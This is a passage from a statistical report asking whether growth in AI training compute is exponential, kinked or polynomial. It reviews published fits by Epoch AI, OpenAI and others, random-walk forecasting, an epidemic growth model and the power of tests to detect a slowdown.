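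Epoch AI's scores for the hyperbola seem less reliable. A hyperbola with a distant t_c is almost an exponential, so its best score can be worse than the exponential's by at most the penalty for one extra parameter. The published scores imply that the frontier set has about 91 models, which makes that penalty about 4.5 points, but Epoch AI reports a gap of 37. Its fitting routine probably stopped early or hit a limit before finding the best hyperbola.

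Cross-validation replaces the penalty with a test on data not used in the fit. In the 10-fold version, the analyst splits the models into ten groups, fits the curve to nine, measures its errors on the tenth, and repeats this for each group. When Epoch AI compared Chinese and other models, it used cross-validation to choose between curves whose BIC scores differed by less than 2. It chose the curve with the lower cross-validated error or, if those errors differed by less than 5%, the one with fewer parameters.

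This is a weak test of growth shape if the groups are random. The shapes differ most beyond the end of the data, but the fit nearly always includes models released both before and after the ones it has to predict. Hindcasting is a more demanding check, because the analyst fits the curve only to data up to some past date and then forecasts what came later. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies, starting from every year their records allowed.

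Hindcasting may still fail to separate two rival curves. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Moore's law, under which costs fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law, under which they fall as a power of cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Epoch AI uses the bootstrap to put a margin of error on a growth rate. It draws 333 models at random from the 333 in its data, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 90% of the results form the interval. For kinked curves, each round includes a new search for the break date, and the interval can be very wide. For notable models' growth after the break, it runs from 3.9x to 107,494x a year, because in some rounds the break falls as late as October 2023, seven months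 before the data end.

Bootstrapping a single curve cannot test whether that curve is the right one. Epoch AI assumed exponential growth when it broke compute growth down into chip speed, number of chips and training time. The assumption is most questionable for chip speed, which rises in steps from one generation of chips to the next, so Epoch AI also fitted a stepped curve. It found no significant difference in the overall growth rate (p = 0.79). This result supports the estimated rate more than the exponential shape, because curves with very different shapes can share the same start and end points.

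### Errors that are not independent

BIC, the F test and the ordinary bootstrap all treat each AI model as independent evidence. But models from one developer share chips, budgets and staff, and outsiders often estimate their compute with the same assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that the 333 notable models came in groups of five and that errors within a group had a correlation of 0.3. They would then give only as much information about an average as 333/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 151, independent models. The bootstrap can allow for this if the analyst resamples whole developers instead of single models.

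Frontier models also depend on one another. A model enters the frontier only if it ranks in the top ten by training compute at release, so one exceptionally large run raises the threshold for later models. Epoch AI leaves two Go-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its preferred frontier fit because they distort the whole trend.

Farmer and Lafond propose a different model for data recorded over time, the random walk with drift:

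y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is its average yearly change, called the drift, and n is a random shock. Every shock in a random walk permanently shifts the level from which later years grow, whereas in a regression an unusually good year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk forecast technology costs more accurately on average than a regression, especially over short periods. Most of their records were too short to test formally whether shocks persist.

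The random walk makes forecasts much less certain. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes has an error variance of K²(τ + τ²/m). The τ term accounts for future shocks, and the τ²/m term accounts for error in the estimated drift. When the analyst estimates K from the same data, the expected ratio of the squared forecast error to the estimated K² is (τ + τ²/m) multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3).

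Nobody knows the right K for training compute, but Farmer and Lafond provide a rough guide. They found larger shocks in technologies that improved faster, and fitted two curves to the relationship. At fivefold yearly growth, one curve gives a K of 0.31 OOM and the other 0.54 OOM. Both values are extrapolated far beyond the data, in which the fastest case, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of 2.3 a year. The table uses K = 0.3 and m = 6, for the years 2020 to 2026, and shows the result next to Epoch AI's interval for frontier language models.

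| 90% interval | Epoch AI's interval | Random walk, K = 0.3 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth factor | 4x to 6x | 3.1x to 8.0x |
| Total growth over the next four years | 256x to about 1,300x | 33x to about 12,000x |

The random walk's range easily includes the 108x of the first section's degree-21 polynomial, but Epoch AI's range does not. Adding more models would not narrow the random walk's range much, because the standard error of the drift, K/√m, depends on the number of years, not the number of models. A random walk can also appear to change shape. A few upward shocks followed by downward ones look like a flattening curve, so tests that assume independent errors will find kinks and curvature too often.

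A pure random walk probably overstates the uncertainty. If Epoch AI overestimates one model's compute, the mistake does not make the next model larger, so some of the scatter is temporary, as a regression assumes. With temporary errors, an unusually large yearly rise tends to be followed by a small one. But Farmer and Lafond found that changes in their cost data tended to persist, which may be partly because they used yearly averages. They extended the random walk so that a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. With θ at 0.5, long-range forecasts would have error bars about a third wider than the simple random walk's.

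## What have published fits found about the shape of growth?

Published fits have found that training compute grows exponentially, at rates that have changed more than once. For the largest models, growth slowed around 2018 and has since been roughly 4x to 5x a year. For all notable models, no other curve that researchers have tried fits clearly better than a single exponential. But nobody appears to have tested a polynomial in time against an exponential, so the 2018 slowdown is the closest thing to evidence for polynomial growth.

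### A 3.4-month doubling time, then an apparent stall

In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5x a year, which they rounded to 10x. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017.

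The trend rested on only 15 systems. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail to estimate it. They counted operations where they could and otherwise used the hardware method, usually assuming 33% utilisation. They aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3, which is small against a 300,000-fold rise. The choice of systems probably mattered more, because the largest one came near the end of the period and pulled the line upward. They fitted only an exponential curve. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and put the doubling time before 2012 at about two years.

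In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) argued that the trend had ended just as OpenAI published it. He added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling in the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that a run on trend would have been roughly 100 times larger than GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. If anything, that understates the gap, because three and a half years of doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied AlphaGo Zero's compute by about 5,000.

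Readers soon questioned one of his figures. Lyzhov had put AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. One commenter pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have removed most of the stall in the trend. Lyzhov replied that whoever made this calculation had misread DeepMind's description and assumed that all 600 versions of the system had trained for the full 14 days. Another commenter then noticed that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10²². The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40.

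Comparing two record holders is also a poor way to measure growth. If the first is exceptionally large, growth after it will look slow however steadily the rest of the field is growing. (Epoch AI has since cut its estimate for AlphaGo Zero to about 1/300 of the figure Lyzhov used, a revision that a later section takes up.)

### Three eras and a separate trend for the largest models

A larger dataset showed less dramatic growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of their training compute. It calculated margins of error from 1,000 bootstrap rounds, multiplying every compute estimate in each round by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates.

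| Models | Period | Number of models | Doubling time, with 95% interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5x |
| Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3x |
| Large-scale | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3x |

The first two rows rule out both a single polynomial and a single exponential for the whole record, because the yearly growth factor rose from 1.5x to 4.3x. It would fall under a polynomial and stay constant under an exponential. Either shape is still possible for growth that started around 2010.

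The third row is the first, weak sign of a slowdown in this dataset. The large-scale models had far more compute than others of about the same date. Sevilla and colleagues picked them out by eye, then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced the selection. Lower thresholds gave similar doubling times, of up to 11.6 months. The intervals in the second and third rows overlap slightly, and they warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. When they looked only at models that set a new compute record, leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time barely changed, from 7.2 months before 2016 to 7.5 months after.

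They also checked whether their data contradicted OpenAI's. Training compute doubled every 3.7 months across their 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017, close to OpenAI's 3.4 months. It doubled every 4.5 months across the 62 models from then until February 2022. A single line through both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either period alone, because the two separate lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a 20-fold drop that reflects the separate fits rather than a real fall in compute. Several very large game-playing systems at the end of the first period probably made its line steeper. A growth rate fitted to a short period can therefore depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

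Sevilla and colleagues considered whether one trend had slowed after 2017 or a second trend, of models trained with very large amounts of compute, had split off from the main one in late 2015. Neither explanation involves a curve that bends gradually. The researchers favoured the second, partly because the single trend had failed to predict what came after 2017.

### Lohn's kink

Lohn was the first of these researchers to publish a formal comparison of growth shapes. He used Epoch AI's data, keeping only models trained with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line, with slower growth after the kink, scored 32 BIC points better than a straight line. Taken at face value, that difference implies odds of about 9 million to one in favor of the kinked line. The odds were 50 million to one on the Akaike Information Criterion, a similar score that penalizes each parameter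 by 2 points regardless of sample size.

The data are weaker than these odds suggest. If the kink added two parameters, both scores can be correct only for a set of about 40 models. The calculation also ignores the dependence between frontier models described earlier. For example, one exceptionally large run would raise the line before the kink and keep later, smaller models out of the data. Lohn's other evidence was that the gap between OpenAI's main releases grew from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. That is suggestive, but it covers only three intervals at one company.

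### Epoch AI's comparison of four curves

The most complete comparison is by Sevilla and Roldán, published in 2024 for Epoch AI. They fitted a simple exponential, a kinked exponential, a kinked exponential with a jump in level at the kink, and a hyperbola. They ran 1,000 bootstrap rounds and tenfold cross-validation on each. The table shows each alternative's BIC minus the simple exponential's, so a negative number favors the alternative. The percentages are the share of bootstrap resamples in which the alternative had the lower BIC.

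| Data, up to May 2024 | Simple exponential | Kink | Kink and jump | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.1x a year | +6.2 (42%) | +9.5 (46%) | +2.7 (24%) |
| Frontier models since 2010, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 5.3x | −20.9 (100%) | −19.2 (100%) | +39.1 (0%) |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5x | +10.5 (23%) | +12.1 (35%) | +10.5 (0%) |
| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | 10.0x | −14.9 (98%) | −15.5 (98%) | +18.7 (0%) |
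| Google DeepMind's top models since 2012 | 4.9x | −26.1 (100%) | −33.7 (100%) | +7.8 (0%) |

For notable models, no rival curve robustly beats the simple exponential. The percentages make the rivals look more competitive than they are, because a resample contains some models several times and each copy counts as new evidence. This makes it easier for a flexible curve to fit a pattern that is not there.

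The hyperbola fit these data slightly better than the exponential before the penalty for its extra parameter (p = 0.08). The best-fitting kink was also an acceleration, to 5.5x a year after December 2018. Both results suggest that the logged data bend slightly upward, if they bend at all. As noted earlier, the best polynomial for such data is nearly an exponential, so it would probably score about 5.8 BIC points worse than the exponential because of the penalty for its extra parameter. This inference from the published scores suggests that data on notable models are unlikely to provide evidence of polynomial growth.

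Frontier models give the opposite result. The kink scores 21 points better, with growth slowing to 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x) in January 2018, though the interval for that date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. The result does not depend on using the top ten models, since a break also scored best in every resample at each cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20.

The hyperbola's loss of 39 points should count against it less than it seems to, because of the fitting problem described earlier. Still, a slowdown is hard to reconcile with a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

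The 21-point lead implies that adding the kink cut the squared error by about 30% within the data, but on held-out models the error fell only from 0.53 to 0.51, or 4%. Some of the improvement is normally lost on new data, but with nearly 100 models and a handful of parameters, most of it should have carried over. The break date may vary between groups of models, or a few models may account for much of the gain.

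Dependence between models weakens the result further. If frontier models were as correlated as in the previous section's invented example, the lead would shrink from 21 points to roughly 4. The lead would still favour a slowdown, but only at odds of about 9 to 1.

Sevilla and Roldán also treated cross-validation results inconsistently. For Google DeepMind's models, adding a kink to the exponential improved BIC by 26 points, and adding a kink with a jump improved it by 34, but both fits did slightly worse than the simple exponential on held-out models. Epoch AI therefore kept the simple exponential. For frontier models, it accepted a kink with a smaller BIC lead because cross-validation showed a 4% gain. The choice is defensible, since a small gain is better than a loss, but a slightly stricter rule would have left frontier models with a single exponential too.

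Even if growth changed around 2018, the fits don't establish what changed. The curve with a jump scored within 2 points of the one without, and its growth rate after the break was 4.8x a year, not far below the simple exponential's 5.3x. If the curve with the jump is right, much of the apparent slowdown was a one-off shift in level. Epoch AI preferred the curve without a jump but called the trend sensitive to this choice.

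Across all notable language models, a simple exponential of 9.5x a year was clearly the best fit. Among the ten largest at each date, the kinked curve fit best, with growth slowing to 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x) in mid-2020. If the curve is also allowed to jump, the later rate is 6.7x a year. The kinked curve did better on held-out language models than it had on the frontier as a whole, cutting the error by 18%. The analysis starts in June 2017 because Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 21 notable language models from before that date, which leaves only three years of data before the break.

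The growth rates of individual companies are too uncertain to help much in determining the shape of growth. Training compute grew 5.3x a year for OpenAI's top models (interval 2.5x to 10.2x) and 7.1x a year for Meta's (4.8x to 10.1x). For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, it grew 10.9x a year (4.0x to 62.6x). Epoch AI remarks that a trend that slows over time would fit those five better, but almost any curve that bends would fit so few points well.

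### The test that is missing

None of these studies fitted a polynomial in time. Epoch AI compared the exponential with curves that break suddenly and with a curve that accelerates without limit, but not with one that slows gradually. The closest it came to a gradual slowdown was a curve with a kink towards slower growth.

For frontier models, a polynomial could plausibly have scored best. It needs only one more parameter than a simple exponential, while Epoch AI appears to have counted three more for the kink. The kink improved the fit by about 35 points before a penalty of about 14. A polynomial's penalty would be only 4.6 points, so it would have matched the kink's final score with about three-quarters of the improvement. A smooth curve can often achieve that when the true change is abrupt, and it would do better still if growth had slowed gradually. The kink's 21-point advantage over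 the exponential is therefore evidence of a slowdown, but it does not favour a kink over a polynomial.

The published growth rates give an idea of what such a polynomial would look like. Epoch AI found that frontier compute grew 6.9x a year in data from 2010 to June 2020, and 4.2x a year from 2018 to May 2024. If these were the growth rates in 2015 and 2021, roughly the middles of the two periods, a polynomial matching both would have a degree of 33 and an origin in 1998. This is only a rough illustration, because the two periods overlap and nobody has fitted the curve to data on individual models.

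| Curve | Yearly factor in 2015 | In 2021 | In 2026 | Total growth from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kink in 2018, then constant | 6.9x | 4.2x | 4.2x | 311x |
| Polynomial, degree 33, origin 1998 | 6.9x | 4.2x | 3.2x | 82x |

The polynomial's origin in 1998 doesn't match any obvious start of modern AI training, and no theory predicts a degree of 33. A kink in 2018 could at least reflect something that happened that year. These are reasons to doubt the polynomial as an explanation, but it could still forecast well without a mechanism behind it.

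### Why growth slowed

The explanations for the slowdown imply different growth shapes. If a single change that is now over caused it, growth should have settled at a new constant rate, as in a kinked exponential. If the cause was a pressure that increases with the size of training runs, the growth rate should keep falling, which is closer to a polynomial.

Lohn blamed diminishing returns. He used OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems and assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million. From these, he calculated that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of the problems, a $100 million model about 74%, and a trillion-dollar model only 91%. He also found that users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, mostly downloaded small ones. In July 2023, the two most popular language models there had 110 million and 561 million parameters. He concluded that developers were becoming more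 reluctant to raise their spending.

Lohn's calculation rests on a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error, suitably measured. Returns under such a law diminish at every scale, so it does not explain why growth slowed around 2018 instead of 2014. The difference by then was the absolute cost, which a company can ignore at $10,000 but not at $10 million. The download figures are weaker evidence because, as Lohn acknowledged, the most capable models were not on Hugging Face. Downloaders' reasons for preferring a small model also differ from developers' reasons for training a large one.

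Later training runs also count against his forecast. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest known run grew 24-fold, or 3.9x a year. That is close to the rate since 2018, although under his forecast growing reluctance should have pushed growth well below that rate.

Epoch AI suggests a "compute overhang" instead. Before 2018, AI experiments were small relative to the hardware that already existed, so once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could expand quickly by using more of that hardware. Training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to build, so growth slowed.

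Two of the worked examples in OpenAI's 2018 analysis support this account. AlexNet's developers used two chips for five or six days. In late 2016, Google researchers used 800 chips for 28 days to search automatically for good network designs. The Google project used about 5,400 times as much compute. A factor of 400 came from the number of chips, 5 from longer training and only 2.7 from faster chips. Growth in the number of chips could not have continued at this rate for long, whatever the returns. Another 400-fold increase over the next four years would have required 320,000 chips by the end of 2020, whereas about 1,000 newer chips could have trained GPT-3 in a month.

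The overhang is also consistent with the later slowdown among language models. Until about 2020, the largest language models used less training compute than the largest AI models of other kinds, so their developers could increase compute 10x a year by copying methods and budgets that others had already tried. When language models reached the overall frontier, their growth slowed to about the frontier's rate. The 2020 break is therefore probably not a second slowdown in AI as a whole. It could also mislead anyone fitting a polynomial to language models alone, because the end of this catch-up would look like a steadily declining growth rate.

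Epoch AI says it is not confident in the overhang explanation, and other causes may have contributed. Sevilla and colleagues had listed four possible causes of the slower growth of large-scale models: the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building and running large clusters, limited budgets, and secret large models. The shortage came too late to cause a break in 2018. The difficulty of building clusters is part of the overhang explanation, and limited budgets are close to Lohn's explanation. Secret models would make growth look slower than it was, a possibility that the section on missing models examines.

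The overhang explains the timing better than diminishing returns do, and it favours a kink over a polynomial. Growth after the kink still may not be exponential, because budgets, power supplies and chip production could all slow it again as training runs become larger.

### Fits since 2024

Later fits have updated the growth rate without testing the shape. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute for 428 notable models released from 2010 to September 2025 and found growth of 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. The headline on the same page gives 4.4x. The line accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute. The page justifies the straight line by citing the 2024 comparison, which did not include a polynomial. Another Epoch AI fit, from the breakdown of compute growth in the previous section, gave 4.2x a year.

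*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of computation, reports that training compute grew 3.5x a year, based on a log-linear fit to twelve frontier models from 2012 to 2026. Its approximate end points, 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet and 3 × 10²⁶ for the largest runs of 2026, imply a faster average of about 4.8x a year. With only twelve models, the choice of the ten in between can change the fitted rate by that much.

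Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for notable models rose from 4.1x with data to May 2024 to 4.7x with data to September 2025. This is weak evidence against polynomial growth, since adding later years would be expected to lower the average rate if growth were steadily slowing. But Epoch AI also added and revised older models between the two estimates, so the later data may not explain the whole rise.

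We can use the models behind the newer fit to check crudely whether the frontier kept slowing. The table tracks the record for largest training run from a July 2012 image model (6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP) to Grok 4. Google's translation system GNMT held the record in late 2016, but its compute estimate is shaky. OpenAI's 2018 estimate includes a guessed factor of about 32 to allow for unknown amounts of data, and Epoch AI's figure is almost the same as that estimate. The last column therefore replaces GNMT with the next-largest model of the time, which came from Google's search for network designs.

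| Period | Yearly growth of the record | Without GNMT |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to late 2016 | 9.1x | 6.7x |
| Late 2016 to May 2020 (GPT-3) | 2.9x | 4.0x |
| May 2020 to July 2025 (Grok 4) | 4.2x | 4.2x |

In both versions, growth slows sharply after 2016 and does not slow again after 2020, as expected if the trend has a kink. Under the degree-33 polynomial above, growth would fall from about 5.0x in the second period to 3.8x in the third. A handful of record holders is too few to rule out a drop that small, particularly when a different estimate for one of them can change the middle rate from 2.9x to 4.0x.

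## Could a polynomial be told from an exponential with this much data?

The compute record rules out low-degree polynomials, such as cubics, because they could not have produced a 10,000-fold rise since 2020. But it is much weaker evidence against polynomials of degree 10 or more, whose yearly growth factor falls slowly. Even if the yearly factor for language models had fallen from 10x to 3x in six years, a standard test on about 40 models would probably have missed the decline.

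### One equation for both shapes

The generalized-growth model, which Viboud and colleagues took from demography and applied to epidemics, is the equation dC/dt = rC^p from the first section, where p = 1 means an exponential and p = 1 − 1/m a polynomial of degree m. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing the reproduction number of epidemics with early sub-exponential growth dynamics*, give the solution for any p below 1, so the degree need not be a whole number:

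C(t) = [r(1 − p)t + A]^(1/(1 − p)), where A = C(0)^(1 − p)

C(0) is the starting value. This is the same curve as a(t − t₀)^m, with its origin mA/r years before time zero.

Dividing the original equation by C gives a relative growth rate of r/C^(1/m). On this reading, relative growth slows because C has become large. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the relative growth rate by 10^(−1/m), a cut of 54% for a cubic, 18% for a polynomial of degree 11.7 and 7% for one of degree 33. This fits the idea that larger training runs are harder to pay for and build, although the equation doesn't explain why the cut would be any particular size.

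### Twenty outbreaks

Viboud and colleagues fitted the model to the rising phase of 20 disease outbreaks, using the number of new cases per day, week or year. They fixed C(0) at the first observation. Their estimates of p averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.98. To get the 95% intervals, they simulated 200 outbreaks from each fitted curve, added random noise and estimated p again. The last column below converts each interval for p into degrees.

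| Outbreak | Data points | p, with 95% interval | Equivalent degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 19 | 0.98 (0.91–1.0) | 11 to exponential |
| Smallpox, Khulna, 1972 | 9 | 0.95 (0.85–1.0) | 6.7 to exponential |
| Ebola, Guéckédou, 2014 | 11 | 0.71 (0.31–1.0) | 1.4 to exponential |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 9 | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| Ebola, Bomi, 2014 | 8 | 0.14 (0–0.37) | 1.0 to 1.6 |

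In 13 of the 20 outbreaks, the whole interval for p lies below 1, which counts against exponential growth. No outbreak had more than 20 data points, so a short record can be enough to tell polynomial from exponential growth when p is far from 1. At p = 0.5, for example, the cumulative number of cases grows only as the square of time.

The method is much weaker when p is close to 1. Even the narrowest interval that reaches 1, San Francisco's, includes everything from a degree-11 polynomial to an exponential. In the Guinean district of Guéckédou, the interval runs from slower-than-quadratic to exponential growth.

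A narrow interval for p can also allow very different forecasts. Viboud and colleagues found that small changes in p had a large effect on the size of simulated epidemics. Likewise, if compute rose 10,000-fold from 2020 to 2026, it would grow another 38-fold over the next four years with p = 0.915, but 464-fold if growth were exponential.

### What carries over to training compute

The equation is easy to apply here, with C as the compute of frontier models. An analyst can fit the logged version of the curve by searching over origins, as described earlier, and use an F test or BIC to compare it with the exponential, which is the special case p = 1. Viboud and colleagues did not allow p to exceed 1, but it would be sensible to remove that limit because it would hide any faster-than-exponential growth in compute.

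Their treatment of errors does not apply to compute estimates. They assumed Poisson noise, under which a count of 100 cases has a typical error of 10% and a count of 10,000 has one of 1%. Errors in compute estimates are multiplicative, and they do not shrink in percentage terms as models get bigger.

The curve's starting level must also be estimated, not fixed at the first data point. A health authority's first weekly count may be incomplete, but an early compute estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten, and forcing the curve through it would distort the rest of the fit.

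C also means something different in the two settings, though this is less obvious. In an epidemic, C is a running total, and analysts fit its increases, which health authorities record directly. For frontier AI, C is the compute used in an individual training run. Nobody records its increases, and subtracting one run's estimated compute from another's would give a very large error.

Epidemiologists also have reasons to expect polynomial growth. Chowell and colleagues simulated outbreaks in which people mostly met the same contacts, changed their behaviour as the disease spread, or mixed unevenly. All three can produce slower-than-exponential growth well before the disease runs out of people to infect. The equation therefore describes something about how cases cause further cases. Training runs do not cause one another in the same way, although revenue from one model can help pay for its successor.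 For compute, the equation is a convenient family of curves with no established mechanism behind it.

### Low degrees fail on size alone

A cubic that starts at time t₀ has a relative growth rate of 3/(t − t₀). Growth of 5x a year requires a rate of 1.61, so a cubic grows that fast only for its first 1.9 years. One that started at the beginning of 2018 would have grown by (8/2)³, or 64-fold, between the beginning of 2020 and the beginning of 2026. Epoch AI puts the actual rise among the five largest language models at about 10,000-fold. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the rise would be about 1,000-fold, still far more than the cubic gives.

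A cubic with a later starting date can match the total growth but not its timing. If it started in September 2019, it could grow 10,000-fold over those six years, but it would have grown less than fivefold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, when the largest known training run grew 24-fold. If those two estimates are right, any polynomial that started before GPT-3 needs a degree of at least 5 to grow that much over the same period, and one that started in 2010 needs a degree of about 20.

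The table shows polynomials that grow 10,000-fold from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026, with an exponential for comparison. Each yearly factor is the relative growth rate at the start of that year, converted to a multiple per year.

| Origin | Degree | p | Yearly factor in 2020 | In 2026 | Growth from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.6 | 0.85 | 28x | 2.3x | 15x |
| 2015 | 11.7 | 0.915 | 10x | 2.9x | 38x |
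| 2010 | 19.6 | 0.95 | 7.1x | 3.4x | 79x |
| 1998 | 38 | 0.97 | 5.7x | 3.9x | 164x |
| 1950 | 112 | 0.99 | 5.0x | 4.4x | 313x |
| None (exponential) | – | 1 | 4.6x | 4.6x | 464x |

Total growth is not enough to distinguish these rows, even though the first polynomial implies that growth has slowed drastically and the last is nearly an exponential. Distinguishing them requires knowing whether the growth rate is falling, and how fast.

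The published slowdown among frontier models points to the lower half of the table. The previous section's degree-33 polynomial came from placing Epoch AI's growth rates of 6.9x and 4.2x a year in 2015 and 2021, which gives two equations:

m/(2015 − t₀) = ln 6.9 = 1.93

m/(2021 − t₀) = ln 4.2 = 1.44

Dividing one equation by the other gives the origin, near 1998, and either equation then gives the degree. This curve would have grown only about 2,900-fold from 2020 to 2026. Part of the gap may be because the curve describes frontier models of every kind, and the largest language models were still catching up with that frontier until about 2020.

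The estimates of the polynomial's degree and origin are also very imprecise. If growth slowed from 8.0x to 3.6x, the sharpest slowdown within Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the degree is 20 and the origin is in 2005. If it slowed from 5.9x to 4.9x, the mildest slowdown within those intervals, the degree is 91 and the origin is in 1964.

### Would a test notice a falling growth rate?

Suppose that the polynomial with degree 11.7 and an origin in 2015 is correct. Although its yearly growth factor drops from 10x to 3x in six years, an exponential growing 4.5x a year stays close to it throughout. The exponential is too high by a factor of 2.0 at the start and 1.7 at the end, and too low by a factor of 1.3 in the middle. These gaps are all within the threefold margin of a "Confident" compute estimate. By 2030, the two curves would differ by a factor of 18.

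The chance that a test detects an effect that is really there is called its power. A simple test here is to fit the squared-time curve and check whether its curvature, γ, differs from zero at the 5% level. The best-fitting γ for this polynomial is about −0.042 OOM per year squared. If n models are evenly spaced over T years and have a scatter of σ, the standard error of γ is approximately:

σ × √(180/(n + 4)) / T²

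With 42 models over six years and a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the standard error of the curvature is 0.027. The true curvature is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the test requires about 2.

| Scatter | As a factor | Chance of detection with 42 models | Models needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOM | 2.0x | 71% | 53 |
| 0.5 OOM | 3.2x | 33% | 150 |
| 0.65 OOM | 4.5x | 21% | 260 |

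With only 10 models and a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the chance of detecting the slowdown is 12%. A test that could not detect the slowdown would still give a positive result 5% of the time by chance.

These figures assume that the models are evenly spaced from the beginning of 2020 to the beginning of 2026 and that their errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same scatter throughout. Over that period, 42 models is seven a year, slightly more than the rate in Epoch AI's frontier set. A scatter of 0.3 OOM is close to a best case, because "Confident" estimates would produce about that much even if every model otherwise lay exactly on the curve. The scatter of the ten largest language models around Epoch AI's kinked trend is about 0.65 OOM, assuming the published errors are in OOM, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic.

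If an analyst tests only for a slowdown, the three chances rise to 81%, 45% and 32%. This is reasonable if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the data, but harder to defend after the published fits have suggested a slowdown.

Failing to find a bend is weak evidence that growth is exponential. With a scatter of 0.65 orders of magnitude, the two-sided test would find no bend 95% of the time if growth were exponential and 79% of the time if it followed this polynomial. Finding no bend should therefore raise the odds of the exponential over this polynomial by a factor of only about 1.2.

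Dependence between models lowers the chance of detecting the slowdown. If models clustered as in the earlier invented example, where 333 models carried only as much information as 151 independent ones, the chance would fall from 33% to about 17%. If each year's shocks instead shifted the level permanently, as in a random walk with a typical yearly shock of 0.3 OOM, the chance of detecting the slowdown from six yearly changes would be about 16%.

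Waiting helps more than collecting extra models, at least when errors are independent. The standard error of γ is inversely proportional to the square of the period's length, but only roughly to the square root of the number of models. If developers kept releasing seven frontier models a year and compute kept following this polynomial, the chance of telling it from an exponential by the start of 2030 would be 95% at a scatter of 0.5 OOM and 80% at 0.65. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, found a similar pattern in simulated outbreaks, where estimates of growth parameters generally became more precise as the observation period lengthened and less precise as noise increased.

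### A longer record shows a bend but not its shape

Starting in 2010 instead of 2020 makes the exponential much easier to reject. Epoch AI's frontier set, without the two AlphaGo systems, has about 91 models over 14 years and a scatter of about 0.73 OOM. If compute had followed the degree-33 polynomial, and the models were evenly spaced and independent, the same test would have detected the curvature about 99% of the time. With the clustering described above, that rate falls to about 80%. The published fits to these data favour a slowdown, which is unsurprising given these detection rates.

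But rejecting a single exponential does not establish a polynomial. If growth was 6.9x a year until January 2018 and 4.2x a year afterwards, the polynomial that follows this kinked curve most closely from 2010 to May 2024 has a degree of about 47 and an origin around 1989. (Its degree is higher than 33 because it has to match the whole curve rather than two rates at chosen dates.) Over that period, the polynomial and the kinked curve never differ by more than a factor of 1.6, while individual models typically lie a factor of 5 from the trend.

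With 91 models, the kinked curve, if true, would fit better than this polynomial by less than one BIC point on average, before any penalty for extra parameters. A ten-point difference would require data on about 1,000 frontier models. Yet from 2026 to 2030, compute would grow 134-fold under the polynomial and 311-fold under the kinked curve. The longer record can therefore show that growth slowed sometime after 2010, but not whether it is still slowing, which a forecaster needs to know.

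Adding data from before 2010 does not solve this, because growth sped up around then and no single polynomial or exponential fits the whole record, as discussed in the previous section.

### Five GPT models

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew 10.9x a year, but with only five models, the 90% interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x. Over four years, that range amounts to between 256-fold and 15-million-fold growth.

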